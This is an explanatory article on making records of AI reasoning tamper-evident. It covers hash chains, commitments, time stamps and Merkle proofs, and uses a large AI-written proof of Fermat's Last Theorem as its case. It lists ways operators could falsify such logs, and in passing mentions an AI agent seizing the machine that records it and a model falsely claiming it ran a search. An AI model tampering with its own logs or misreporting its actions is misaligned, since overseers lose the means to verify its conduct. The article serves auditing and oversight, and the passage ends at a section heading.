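# Tamper-evident and verifiable records of AI deliberation

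## What an AI deliberation record is and how it could mislead

An AI deliberation record is the stored text of an AI system's reasoning: the prompts, the model's outputs, the results of any tools it used, the settings, and the order in which these occurred. Developers keep such records for debugging and other ordinary purposes. The records also serve as evidence when a system reaches a conclusion through more text than anyone can read and the party that ran it asks others to accept the conclusion. Those people have little else to judge it by, and the record usually comes from the party whose honesty is in question. Cryptographers have methods, some decades old, that make it hard to falsify a stored record unnoticed, and researchers have begun to adapt these methods to language models.

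Some proposals would rely heavily on such records. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord promoted, as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people work out what the most flourishing society would be. The process could be slow, because Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that each year of delay would lose about one part in five billion of humanity's potential, or roughly two parts in a million over 10,000 years. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for that long, with AI agents doing moral philosophy and supplying arguments while humans judged what was right and wrong. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that thinkers in the field now take weeks or months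 seriously because AI would do so much of the work, though he doubts that people can change what they value so fast. If humans still make the moral judgments in a process that short, they will be judging arguments they mostly have not read.

### Six billion tokens

A recent case in mathematics shows how much text AI agents can produce. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof for human readers in 1995. The new work was a formalization, a translation of the argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens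 (the word fragments in which a model writes).

If a log divides that text into entries of 1,000 tokens, each stored and hashed as a whole, the record has 6 million entries, and the agents produced more than six every second. The full count would be higher, because this leaves out prompts and tool results. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 300,000 hours, or 150 working years, to read the outputs. Smaller projects also produce too much for one person to read in practice. A Claude model found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function over two sessions and, Anthropic says, 31 million output tokens. That makes 31,000 entries and about nine months of full-time reading.

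Outsiders saw very little of the Fermat text. Anthropic discloses that the excerpts in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a 17-page companion to the proof, were "chosen mostly by Claude", that the agents' working names were replaced, and that some passages were cut short. Anthropic also removed the agents' notes from the published proof because, by Claude's account in the same document, they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

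None of this matters much for the theorem itself, because nobody needs the record to check it. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code, ran a tool that compares the proved statement with a reference version, and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out". Using a machine checker still requires some trust, as the security firm Trail of Bits showed within days in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string where the compiled code returned the whole string. Anything follows from that contradiction, and Lean 4.33.1 accepted a bogus proof of the same theorem. The bogus proof needs an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust its compiler, and listing the proof's axioms exposes it. Anthropic's build fails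 if the proof rests on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

No proof checker like Lean can verify a conclusion about how people ought to live. Readers can weigh the arguments they are shown, but they depend on the record to learn how the system reached its conclusion and what else it considered.

### Four claims

The operator, who runs the deliberation and publishes the record, makes four claims by offering it as evidence. These claims are easy to confuse, and some can be true while others are false.

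- **The record is unaltered.** Every entry reads today as it read when the operator first fixed it, and stands in the same place. Anthropic's chart of theorems proved over time dips on the seventh day, which Anthropic explains as a rewiring of the dependency tree rather than lost work. The explanation is plausible, but a reader who holds only the chart cannot test it.
- **The record is complete.** Nothing within its stated scope is missing. The scope needs care: several earlier attempts at the Fermat proof failed, yet supplied about 7% of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines, and a record that starts on the first day of the successful run leaves them out. Completeness also covers what people typed, such as the researcher's occasional instructions about which theorem to finish soon.
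- **The text came from the stated model on the stated inputs.** Anthropic describes the Fermat model as an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Outsiders cannot run it, so they cannot compare its behaviour with the excerpts.
- **The reruns were separate.** If an operator reports that ten runs reached the same answer, no output of one run could have affected another. (Separate runs of one model can still share its errors.) When the Fermat proof closed, four agents each read its status for themselves within about a minute. All four queried the same platform, so their agreement is worth little more than one reading.

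An operator who invents a whole deliberation, publishes it and never touches it again has an unaltered record of something that did not happen.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Most of the defences start from a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 64 hexadecimal digits, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so someone who kept the old hash can detect even a changed comma without having kept the text.

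That makes a hash usable as a commitment, a short value that fixes some data now so that a later change shows. A bare hash gives short texts away, however. Suppose the operator publishes the hash of a one-word verdict, "yes" or "no", and means to reveal the word next month. Anyone can hash both words today and see which one matches. A salted commitment closes this gap with a long random number r, the salt, which the operator hashes together with the message m:

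c = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The operator publishes c and keeps r and m private. To test a guess at m, an outsider now has to guess r as well. Next month the operator reveals both, and anyone can recompute c. To change the verdict before then, the operator would need to find another salt and message pair with the same hash.

A digital signature ties a value to whoever holds a secret key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public numbers are 33 and 3 and the secret number is 7. To sign the value 5, the holder raises it to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 5⁷ mod 33 = 14. Anyone can check the signature 14 with the public numbers, since 14³ mod 33 = 5. An outsider could work out the secret from numbers this small, so real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits. In practice, the signer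 signs a hash of the text. The signature shows that the key holder signed exactly that text, but not that the text is true, since an operator can sign an invented transcript as easily as a real one.

### How a model's text comes about

A language model writes one token at a time. A token may be a word or a piece of one, so "unaltered" might become "un", "alter" and "ed". The model's weights are numbers set by training, and the model uses them to score each possible next token based on the text so far. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes of memory, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on how outsiders could verify facts about AI systems.

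A toy model might have just two weights, 2 and 1, which serve directly as the scores for the tokens "yes" and "no". If the operator changes the first weight to 0.5, the model starts to prefer "no" and is now a different model, even if its name stays the same.

A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. With the original weights, the toy model gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model picks the top-scoring token every time. To sample the next token at T = 1, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if it is below 0.73. The number comes from a generator that starts from a seed. If seed 7 yields a first draw of 0.80, it does so on every rerun, and the toy model writes "no" each time.

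To say where a text came from, an operator has to state the weights, the full input, the temperature and the seed. Even then, an honest rerun may produce a different text. According to the workshop summary, the result can change when a graphics chip adds the same numbers in a different order. It can also change because of the routing in models that send each token through only some of their parts.

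### Who has to be honest

Besides the operator, four parties matter. The model provider holds the weights and could sign each output as it leaves the model. The log keeper stores the entries and publishes commitments to them. A witness is an outside party that countersigns the state of the log only if it extends the last state the witness saw. The reader, who might be a court, a journalist or another program, decides what to believe.

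One company can hold several of these roles. In the Fermat case, Anthropic was both operator and model provider. The nearest thing to a log keeper was Prove2Me, which stored the theorem statements and their status, and that platform came from the Columbia University group of an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic's accounts mention no witness. Buzzard, the outside reader, worked partly on a 500-gigabyte machine that Anthropic gave him access to. Nothing here suggests misconduct, and the arrangement is harmless for a theorem because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check. But if a moral deliberation were recorded this way, every signature on the record would depend on trusting the operator. Dividing the roles helps. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a system for chat histories in which the user and the server must both sign the state of an account, so neither can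 later disown it.

### Ways to cheat

Xing and colleagues start from the premise that ordinary chat records are weak evidence. People can forge screenshots and silently edit exported text, and a platform can often change what its sharing links point to. Courts already receive such material. Investigators in *United States v. Rinderknecht* cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as a sign of intent. In cases like this, the authenticity of the records depends on seized devices, admissions and the assumption that nobody altered the platform's logs.

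Even a small change to a record of 6 million entries could mislead readers. On the last day of the Fermat run, one agent reported that a false lemma had passed its own review before another agent caught it. An operator who wanted the reviewers to look reliable could delete the review that missed the error. On the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still put the rest of one major theorem at "1–3 weeks", and they finished it that evening. Replacing that estimate with a shorter, backdated one would make them look like better forecasters. Some gaps are innocent, though. Xing and colleagues point out that users regenerate answers, edit old prompts and branch off, so even a history without tampering need not be a single line.

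| What the operator does | Claim it breaks | Technique that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits an entry | Unaltered | Hash chain, in which each hash also covers the hash before it |
| Deletes an entry | Unaltered and complete | Hash chain, or a Merkle proof that the old log is a prefix of the new one |
| Reorders entries | Unaltered | Hash chain |
| Backdates an entry | Unaltered | Time stamps from an outside service |
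| Shows different versions to different readers | Unaltered, for at least one reader | Witnesses, and readers who compare what they received |
| Never logs an entry | Complete | Logging by the provider or the hardware, outside the operator's control |
| Runs in private and publishes the favourite | Complete | Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before any run starts |
| Invents text, or swaps in another model | Stated model and inputs | Provider signatures, attested hardware, recomputation, proofs of inference |
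| Copies one run and presents it as another | Separate runs | Seeds from a public source of randomness, and evidence that the runs were isolated |

Private selection can mislead even when every published word is genuine. The toy model answers "yes" 73% of the time. An operator who wants a "no" and runs it ten times in private has a 96% chance of getting at least one, and can then publish only that run, with its real weights, real seed and an intact hash.

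### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

The techniques in the table make a record tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Somebody can still change the record, but anyone who compares it with an earlier commitment can detect the change. Xing and colleagues trace this aim to the secure audit logs of Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, which let a later audit detect changes to old entries even if an attacker has since taken over the logging machine. A mismatched hash shows that an entry changed, but it can't restore the original text, and the change goes undetected unless somebody checks.

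Someone also has to hold the earlier commitment outside the operator's control. If the only copies of the hashes are on the operator's disks, the operator can rewrite an entry and recompute all 6 million hashes, which takes an ordinary computer about a minute, and the new record will be internally consistent.

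## Entries, hash chains and time stamps

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. If the operator logs a question and an answer but leaves out the instructions that shaped the answer, the record will be misleading even if the cryptography is flawless. The design of a log therefore starts with deciding what each entry must contain.

### What an entry has to hold

To check a text later, a reader needs everything that determined it, including the full input. Part of that input is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes before a conversation and that outsiders rarely see. A record could include the question "Is it ever right to lie?" but omit a system prompt telling the model to argue that it isn't. In a long deliberation the input also grows, because the model rereads most of what came before, and storing all of it in every entry would repeat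 the same text hundreds of times. Instead, an entry can hold only the new text and identify its parent, the entry it continues from. A reader can then rebuild the input by following the chain of parents back to the start. This works only if the record also includes how the software assembled the input, since many agent programs shorten or summarize old text as they approach the model's length limit.

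The entry should identify the model by a weight commitment, a published value that fixes the weights, and not just by name. It should also include the temperature, the seed, any other sampling settings, and the results of tools such as web searches. The runtime, the ordinary software that runs the tools and passes their results to the model, should log those results itself, because a model can write "I searched and found four studies" without having searched. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) relies on this separation between model and runtime. Only the runtime holds the key to the log, and an agent may treat a safety check as already done, and skip it, only if the log contains that check.

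Published formats store less than this, mostly because their designers had other uses in mind. Xing and colleagues wanted chat histories that could stand up in court. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log for the actions of AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is meant to help investigators reconstruct accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's database.

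| What a reader needs | Xing and colleagues | Sharif | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Full text of the user's prompt | Optional hash | Hashes of the sources the agent retrieved |
| Model's text | Full response | Optional hashes of output and reasoning | Only the action the model proposed |
| Weights | Model name | Optional model name | Hash of the agent software, not of the weights |
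| Sampling settings | Temperature and a one-off number | Hash of the agent's configuration | No field |
| Tool results | No field, apart from uploaded files | Hash | Result or error |
| Position | Hash of the parent, branches allowed | Hash of the previous record, no branches within a session | Hash of the previous event, with a tag for simultaneous events |

None of these formats has a field for a weight commitment. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Readers of a deliberation record want to check the reasoning, so an operator could borrow the structure of their log but not its choice of contents.

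### One encoding for the same data

Software often stores such entries as JSON, a text format of named values. Programs treat `{"seed": 7, "temperature": 1.0}` and `{"temperature":1,"seed":7}` as the same data, but their bytes differ, so their hashes do too. An honest reader who loads an entry and saves it again could get a different hash and suspect tampering.

RFC 8785, a public specification from 2020, gives each piece of JSON data one standard form. It removes spaces, sorts names and sets one way to write numbers, so versions that differ only in these details all become the same text, such as `{"seed":7,"temperature":1}`. It treats every number as a floating-point value, so whole numbers above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, may be rounded. Many programs use seeds larger than this, and the seeds 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 1 come out identical. An operator who wants the seed to be checkable should therefore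 store it as a string.

Boundaries between fields need the same care. Xing and colleagues define the hash of an exchange as a hash of the parent's hash, the prompt Q, the answer A and some settings, joined end to end. The formula puts nothing between Q and A, so someone could move the last sentence of the prompt to the start of the answer without changing the hash. The record would then attribute a person's words to the model. An implementation can prevent this by including each field's length in the hashed data.

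Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, avoids part of the problem by hashing each stored line exactly as the software wrote it. Verifiers can then check the links without agreeing on a standard form, but the file must not be reformatted.

### The chain

In a hash chain each hash covers the current entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the encoded form of entry i, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS" as h₀. Its checker replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

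A toy hash shows the arithmetic. It first adds up the positions of an entry's letters in the alphabet, so "no" becomes 14 + 15 = 29. It then multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0. The deliberation's three entries are the prompt "lie", the model's answer "no" and its closing word "never". The operator later changes "no" to "yes".

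| Entry | Text | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lie | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | no, changed to yes | 29, now 49 | 835 | 855 |
| 3 | never | 64 | 27 | 647 |

If the operator changes only the text, a checker computes 855 for the second entry but finds 835 in the file. If the operator also replaces 835 with 855, the check fails one step later, because hashing 855 with "never" gives 647 and the file has 27. The last hash depends on everything before it, so a reader who kept only the number 27 can detect a change anywhere in the record. Unlike SHA-256, the toy hash makes it easy to alter text undetected, because it gives "no" and "on" the same value.

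Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, built a small Python library that hash-chains the steps of an AI workflow, and tested it in 2,000 randomized trials, 500 each of editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. The checker caught all 2,000 changes. Nakrani notes that this confirms that the code works and is not a new finding, since detection follows from the design of the chain. An edit changes the event's own hash. A swap or a deletion leaves some event pointing to the wrong predecessor. A forged event can point correctly to the one before it, but the genuine event after it still carries the hash of the event that originally preceded it.

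The library took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list (0.24 microseconds). That is still little time compared with a model call, which takes a tenth of a second or more. The time per event rose to about 39 microseconds in a log of 100,000 events, which took 1.21 seconds to verify. At those rates, chaining the 6 million entries of the Fermat record would take one processor core two to four minutes, spread over an 11-day run.

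### What a chain alone misses

In all of Nakrani's trials, the altered log kept its old hashes. An operator who edits the toy record can also replace the old hashes with 855 and 647, and the file then contains no evidence of the change. Storing the latest hash out of the operator's reach would defend against this, but Nakrani leaves that to future work.

Cutting off the end of a record is even easier, because it requires no recomputation. Without its third entry, the toy record ends at 835 and passes every check. An operator could drop the last 10,000 entries of a deliberation, in which the system reversed its conclusion, and present the rest as the whole. Removing the last event breaks no link, so the 500 deletions behind the checker's perfect score presumably all fell earlier in the log.

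Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a hash-chained log of 10,000 events at ten positions, deliberately including the last two. The chain detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event, because no later event follows to expose the change. Grouping the events into batches, each with a Merkle root (a single hash over the whole batch), detected the changes at all ten positions, but only if the attacker didn't also rebuild the batches. The chain detected none of the forks, in which the operator writes two different continuations of the same beginning, because each continuation is consistent by itself. The test detected forks only by comparing the continuations with roots stored outside the operator's control.

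According to Sahu, an outsider needs at least a signed statement of the chain's identity, number of entries and last hash to notice that a log has been shortened. The operator has to hand over this statement before it decides to remove any entries. No chain can help with entries that the operator never wrote, so a later section covers remedies for those.

### When the machine falls into the wrong hands later

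An honest operator can still lose control of the logging machine. A message authentication code (MAC) is a hash that also takes a secret key, so only key holders can compute it. If every entry has a MAC, a thief who gets only the file can't rebuild the chain. But the logging software needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find it there.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, in a technical report of 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, in a conference paper of 1998, solved this with a key that keeps changing. Before the log starts, the machine shares a first key K₁ with a trusted party elsewhere. After each entry (in Bellare and Yee's scheme, after each period) it computes

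Kⱼ₊₁ = H(Kⱼ)

and erases Kⱼ. Suppose someone breaks in after entry 4,000,000. The intruder finds key number 4,000,001 and can forge everything from that point on. To alter entry 3,999,999, the intruder would need an older key, and getting it would mean running the hash function backwards. The trusted party starts from K₁, recomputes every key and checks every MAC. Bellare and Yee named this property forward integrity.

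The intruder can still cut off the end of the log and make it look as though the machine crashed. Schneier and Kelsey had the machine write a closing entry, so that a log without one looks suspicious. Di Ma and Gene Tsudik later proposed combining all the codes into one and erasing the separate ones, so that an intruder who wanted to shorten the log would need an old combined code that no longer exists.

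This scheme assumes that the machine recorded the entry accurately and really erased the key. An operator who plans to cheat from the start can keep a copy of K₁ and rewrite the log later. The trusted party holds the same secret and could also forge entries, which makes the scheme awkward for a public record. Jason Holt's Logcrypt (2006) removed that weakness by letting anyone check the log with public keys. For AI deliberation, forward integrity is most useful against outside hackers, or against an AI agent that gains control of the machine recording it.

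### Time stamps

An entry usually carries the time at which the software wrote it, but whoever controls the machine can change its clock. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta addressed this problem in *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991). The paper starts with a scheme in which a client sends the hash of a document to a service, which adds the date, signs the two together and returns the result as a certificate. The service never sees the document, but it could still collude with a client to backdate a certificate.

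Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the certificates, so that each one includes a hash of link data from the one before it. The service also tells each client who received the next certificate. If Alice, Bob and Carol get consecutive certificates on Monday, the service can't insert a forged one between Bob's and Carol's on Friday, because Carol already holds a certificate that points back to Bob's. Anyone who doubts Bob's date can ask Alice and Carol for their certificates. Haber and Stornetta later founded Surety, which printed a weekly hash covering its certificates as a small notice in *The New York Times*. After that, a forger would have had to alter newspapers in libraries around the world to backdate a document.

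Most commercial time-stamping services follow RFC 3161, a specification from 2001. The client sends a hash, and the service returns a signed token with the hash, the time and a serial number. The protocol doesn't require the service to link its tokens, so readers have to trust the service to keep accurate time and protect its signing key. With a public blockchain, readers don't have to rely on a single service. The operator places the hash in a transaction, thousands of computers store it, and changing it would mean rewriting every later block as well. Bitcoin's 2008 design paper cites Haber and Stornetta's work.

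The last hash of a chain depends on every entry, so a single stamp on it dates all 6 million entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed to put a hash on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and projected the fees. Stamping 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. These projections assume typical fees and an ether price of $2,500, so the ratio between the two costs is more reliable than the dollar amounts. On the same assumptions, one stamp an hour for the 11 days of the Fermat run would cost about $1,800 on Ethereum or 61 cents on the rollup.

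A time stamp shows that data existed by a certain date, but the data may be much older, and it may be false. An operator can invent a month of deliberation in one night and stamp it in the morning. Frequent stamps make this harder. If stamps are hourly, for example, a forger has to finish each hour's text before knowing how the rest will turn out. The operator can still rewrite entries freely until the next stamp. The operator can show that an entry is no older than a given date by including something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's newspaper headlines.

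Time stamps also don't stop an operator from stamping two records, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and later revealing whichever is convenient. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by tying each log to one published blockchain account and counting only the first hash for each batch, so a second, conflicting hash is evidence of cheating. An operator could still open another account in secret, so the defence depends on readers knowing in advance which account counts.

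### Renewing old stamps

If people expect to consult a record decades from now, the hash functions and signatures that protect it may no longer be reliable by then. Researchers found two different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004 and did the same for SHA-1 in 2017. The service's certificate expires, its key may leak, and a large quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use. A draft plan that the US standards agency NIST published in 2024 would disallow those schemes after 2035.

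The solution is to stamp again before the old method fails. If only the signature is ageing, it is enough to get a new stamp on the old token, which proves that the token existed while its signature was still trustworthy. If the hash function is ageing, the operator has to go back to the text:

h′ = H_new(text ‖ old stamp)

and have h′ stamped. Stamping the old token alone would leave a gap. Once someone can produce a second text with the same old hash, the token no longer shows which of the two it belongs to. RFC 4998, a specification from 2007 for long-term archives, distinguishes the two procedures in the same way. The work is modest even for the Fermat record, about 24 gigabytes at four bytes a token, which one computer can rehash in minutes. But somebody must still have the text, and must act in time. After the hash function has failed, a new stamp can't restore what the old one proved.

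### Branches and deletions

Each entry in a hash chain has exactly one successor, but regenerating an answer or editing a prompt creates a branch. Xing and colleagues' design, Verifiable Conversation Transcript, uses three layers to handle these branches as well as deletions.

In the bottom layer, each prompt and its answer form one entry in a hash chain. If the user regenerates the answer to the fifth prompt, the software keeps the old answer and starts a second chain from the fourth entry, so the two branches share the first four entries. In the middle layer, the last hashes of all the branches become the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose root represents the whole conversation. In the top layer, the roots of all the user's conversations form another Merkle tree. The user's device checks that the new top root follows correctly from the one it holds, and then the user and the server both sign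 the new root.

This design suits deliberations because discarded attempts stay visible. An operator who asks the same question ten times leaves ten branches, and can't remove nine of them undetected once both parties have signed. However, if the server returns no valid answer, the prompt never enters the record.

Xing and colleagues timed a Python prototype on a laptop, excluding network delays and the model's running time. With an almost empty account, each operation took 0.26 to 0.31 milliseconds. With 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes of text per entry, adding to, starting, branching or deleting a conversation took 8.5 to 9.1 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58.3. The hashes, roots and signatures added 0.9% to the size of the text. The times above would not hold for millions of entries, because the prototype recomputes much of the account on every change.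 With very short texts, an ordinary update took about 1.7 milliseconds at 20 conversations and about 7 at 100. The design only requires updating the path from the changed entry to the top, so a better implementation could update only that path.

When a user deletes a conversation, its leaf stays. The server replaces the conversation's root with a hash of the old root, a deletion marker and the time. It can then erase the text, and anyone can still see that the conversation existed and when the user deleted it.

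What remains can still give away a short text unless the operator salted it. With salting, the chain covers only the salted commitment cᵢ and the settings sᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ ‖ cᵢ)

To delete the text, the operator destroys it and its salt but keeps cᵢ, so every link can still be verified. Xing and colleagues do not use a separate salt, but the settings they hash include a single-use number that would serve the same purpose if it were long, random and erased along with the text.

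Other designs encrypt the text and destroy the key. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which actions AI agents may take, a clean-up pass wipes the encrypted contents of old rows, keeps the rows and adds an entry recording the wipe. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying a single event's key isn't enough, because their software can derive it again from the key for its batch. Under their formulas, the software can also derive the batch key from a master secret, so the master secret must be destroyed too.

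Sharif replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that holds the original record's hash and a reason for the deletion. The next record's link then matches the stored hash rather than a hash of the tombstone, so the tombstone's other fields, including its link to the previous record, are unprotected. A dishonest operator could delete one record, rewrite everything before it and change the tombstone's link to fit. Sharif recommends, but does not require, a closing record that contains a hash over all the links. That hash would reveal the change, but the draft's checking procedure doesn't compare it. Salted commitments avoid the problem because the link to the previous entry stays outside the part that the operator erases.

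Deleting an entry's text by any method makes it impossible to rehash at renewal, so if SHA-256 ever fails, the commitment to that entry fails too.

### Draft standards and the AI Act

Sharif's and Sahu's formats are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and its submission doesn't imply the Task Force's endorsement. Sharif's draft is dated 29 March 2026 and was due to expire on 29 September. Sahu's followed in August and lists seven other drafts for signed or chained records of what AI agents do. These formats differ on basics such as which bytes to hash, so a record in one format generally won't pass another's checker. Sahu says commercial software for Macs already uses his format.

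Sharif presents his format as a way to comply with Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require hash chains, time stamps or any other protection against tampering. Sharif also attributes two requirements to Article 12 that it doesn't contain. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is in Articles 19 and 26, and the duty to follow recognized standards was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but not in the final text.

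His draft gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date, but the EU has since postponed it. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An AI deliberation about how people ought to live would fall outside the list unless the system also had a part in such decisions.

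## Merkle trees and append-only logs

Suppose a journalist quotes the thousandth entry of the Fermat record, and a reader wants to check the quotation against the latest hash of the chain. That hash depends on everything before it, so the reader has to hash the quoted entry and then each of the 5,999,000 entries that follow. The reader must download almost 24 gigabytes to check a 4-kilobyte entry. If the operator had chained the hashes of the entries instead of their text, the reader would still need 192 megabytes of hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that, in a log of 80 million events, a chain needs 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes, to prove that one event is in the log. Their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

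Ralph Merkle introduced the Merkle tree in his 1979 doctoral thesis. A log keeper hashes entries in pairs instead of one after another, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until a single hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, like the last hash of a chain, but a reader can get from one entry to the root in a few steps.

### Building the tree

Many public logs use the tree that Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) defined in *Certificate Transparency*, also known as RFC 6962. They wrote it for logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its revision, RFC 9162, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, keeps the tree but allows hash functions other than SHA-256. Each entry e becomes a leaf:

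leaf(e) = H(0x00 ‖ e)

Every inner node joins the two hashes x and y below it:

node(x, y) = H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The log keeper splits a list of n entries after the first p, where p is the largest power of two smaller than n. It then applies the same rule to each part and joins the two results with one more node. The number of entries therefore fixes the shape of the tree. For example, seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one.

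The toy hash from the previous section can stand in for H. A leaf's hash is the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet, so "lie" is again 26. The hash of two joined hashes is the remainder when 31 × left + right + 1 is divided by 997, where the 1 replaces the 0x01 byte. The toy deliberation now has seven entries, and the model ends by changing its answer to "yes". The nodes are lettered as in the two specifications.

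```
                    root = 806
                  /            \
            k = 42              l = 500
           /      \            /       \
     g = 836      h = 47    i = 111     \
     /    \      /    \     /    \       \
  a=26   b=29  c=64  d=56  e=98  f=63   j=49
  lie    no    never why   trust sure   yes
```

For example, g is 31 × 26 + 29 + 1 = 836. For the root, 31 × 42 + 500 + 1 = 1,803, which leaves a remainder of 806 when divided by 997.

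The different prefix bytes for leaves and nodes prevent a forgery. Without them, a node would be the plain hash of the two 32-byte hashes below it. An operator could secretly write two texts, join their hashes and log the resulting 64 bytes as one entry that looks like random data. The operator could later show that entry to one reader and the two texts to another, and both versions would fit the same root. With the prefixes, the 64 bytes hash differently as an entry than as a pair of hashes, so only one version fits. A reader who knows the number of entries can also detect the forgery, because the two texts would change the count.

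### Proving that an entry is in the log

To show that "why" is in the toy record, the log keeper sends three hashes: c, g and l. The reader already holds the root and does the rest:

1. Hash "why", which gives 56.
2. Join c on the left: 31 × 64 + 56 + 1 leaves 47, which is h.
3. Join g on the left: 31 × 836 + 47 + 1 leaves 42, which is k.
4. Join l on the right: 31 × 42 + 500 + 1 leaves 806, which is the root.

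If the log keeper had passed off "yes" as this entry, the same steps would have ended at 589. The entry's position determines which side each hash goes on. Counting from zero, "why" is number 3, or 011 in binary. Starting from the rightmost digit, each 1 means the next hash goes on the left, and each 0 means it goes on the right. At the incomplete end of the tree, the rule skips levels, so the last entry, "yes", needs only i and k.

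This list of hashes is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. The Fermat record has six million entries, which is between 2²² and 2²³, so the proof for any one entry needs at most 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes. The zeta-function project has 31,000 entries, so each proof needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

Short proofs are useful when an operator won't publish the whole record. If Anthropic had published a root on each day of the Fermat run, it could have attached a proof to every excerpt it released. The excerpts it did release would have failed the check, because Anthropic had edited them. An operator who expects to redact could log the text in smaller pieces and withhold whole pieces. Each piece would need a salt, since a proof usually includes the hash of the neighbouring entry. Even then, readers would learn only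 that the excerpts came from the log, not whether they were typical of it.

### Proving that the log only grew

A reader who saved an old root will want to know whether the new log still begins with the same entries. Suppose the reader saved the toy root when the record ended at "never". That tree joined g and c, and 31 × 836 + 64 + 1 leaves 59. The log keeper now publishes the root 806 for seven entries and sends c, d, g and l as a consistency proof. The reader checks it in four steps:

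1. Join g and c, which gives 59, the saved root.
2. Join c and d, which gives 47, or h.
3. Join g and h, which gives 42, or k.
4. Join k and l, which gives 806, the new root.

The hashes g and c went into both roots and together fix "lie", "no" and "never", so the new record starts with the same three entries. The hashes d and l cover whatever the operator added later. If the operator had meanwhile changed "no" to "yes", g would have become 856, and joining it with c would have given 679 instead of 59.

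Some consistency proofs are shorter. When the log grows from four entries to seven, the log keeper needs to send only l, because the reader already has k, the old root. In general, the proof for a log of n entries has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, for 6 million entries. With a hash chain, a reader who saved the hash halfway through the Fermat run would have to download the other 3 million entries to check the same thing.

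The log keeper signs each root together with the number of entries, so anyone who kept a signed root can also tell if entries are missing from the end of the log.

### Why an old entry can't change under the same root

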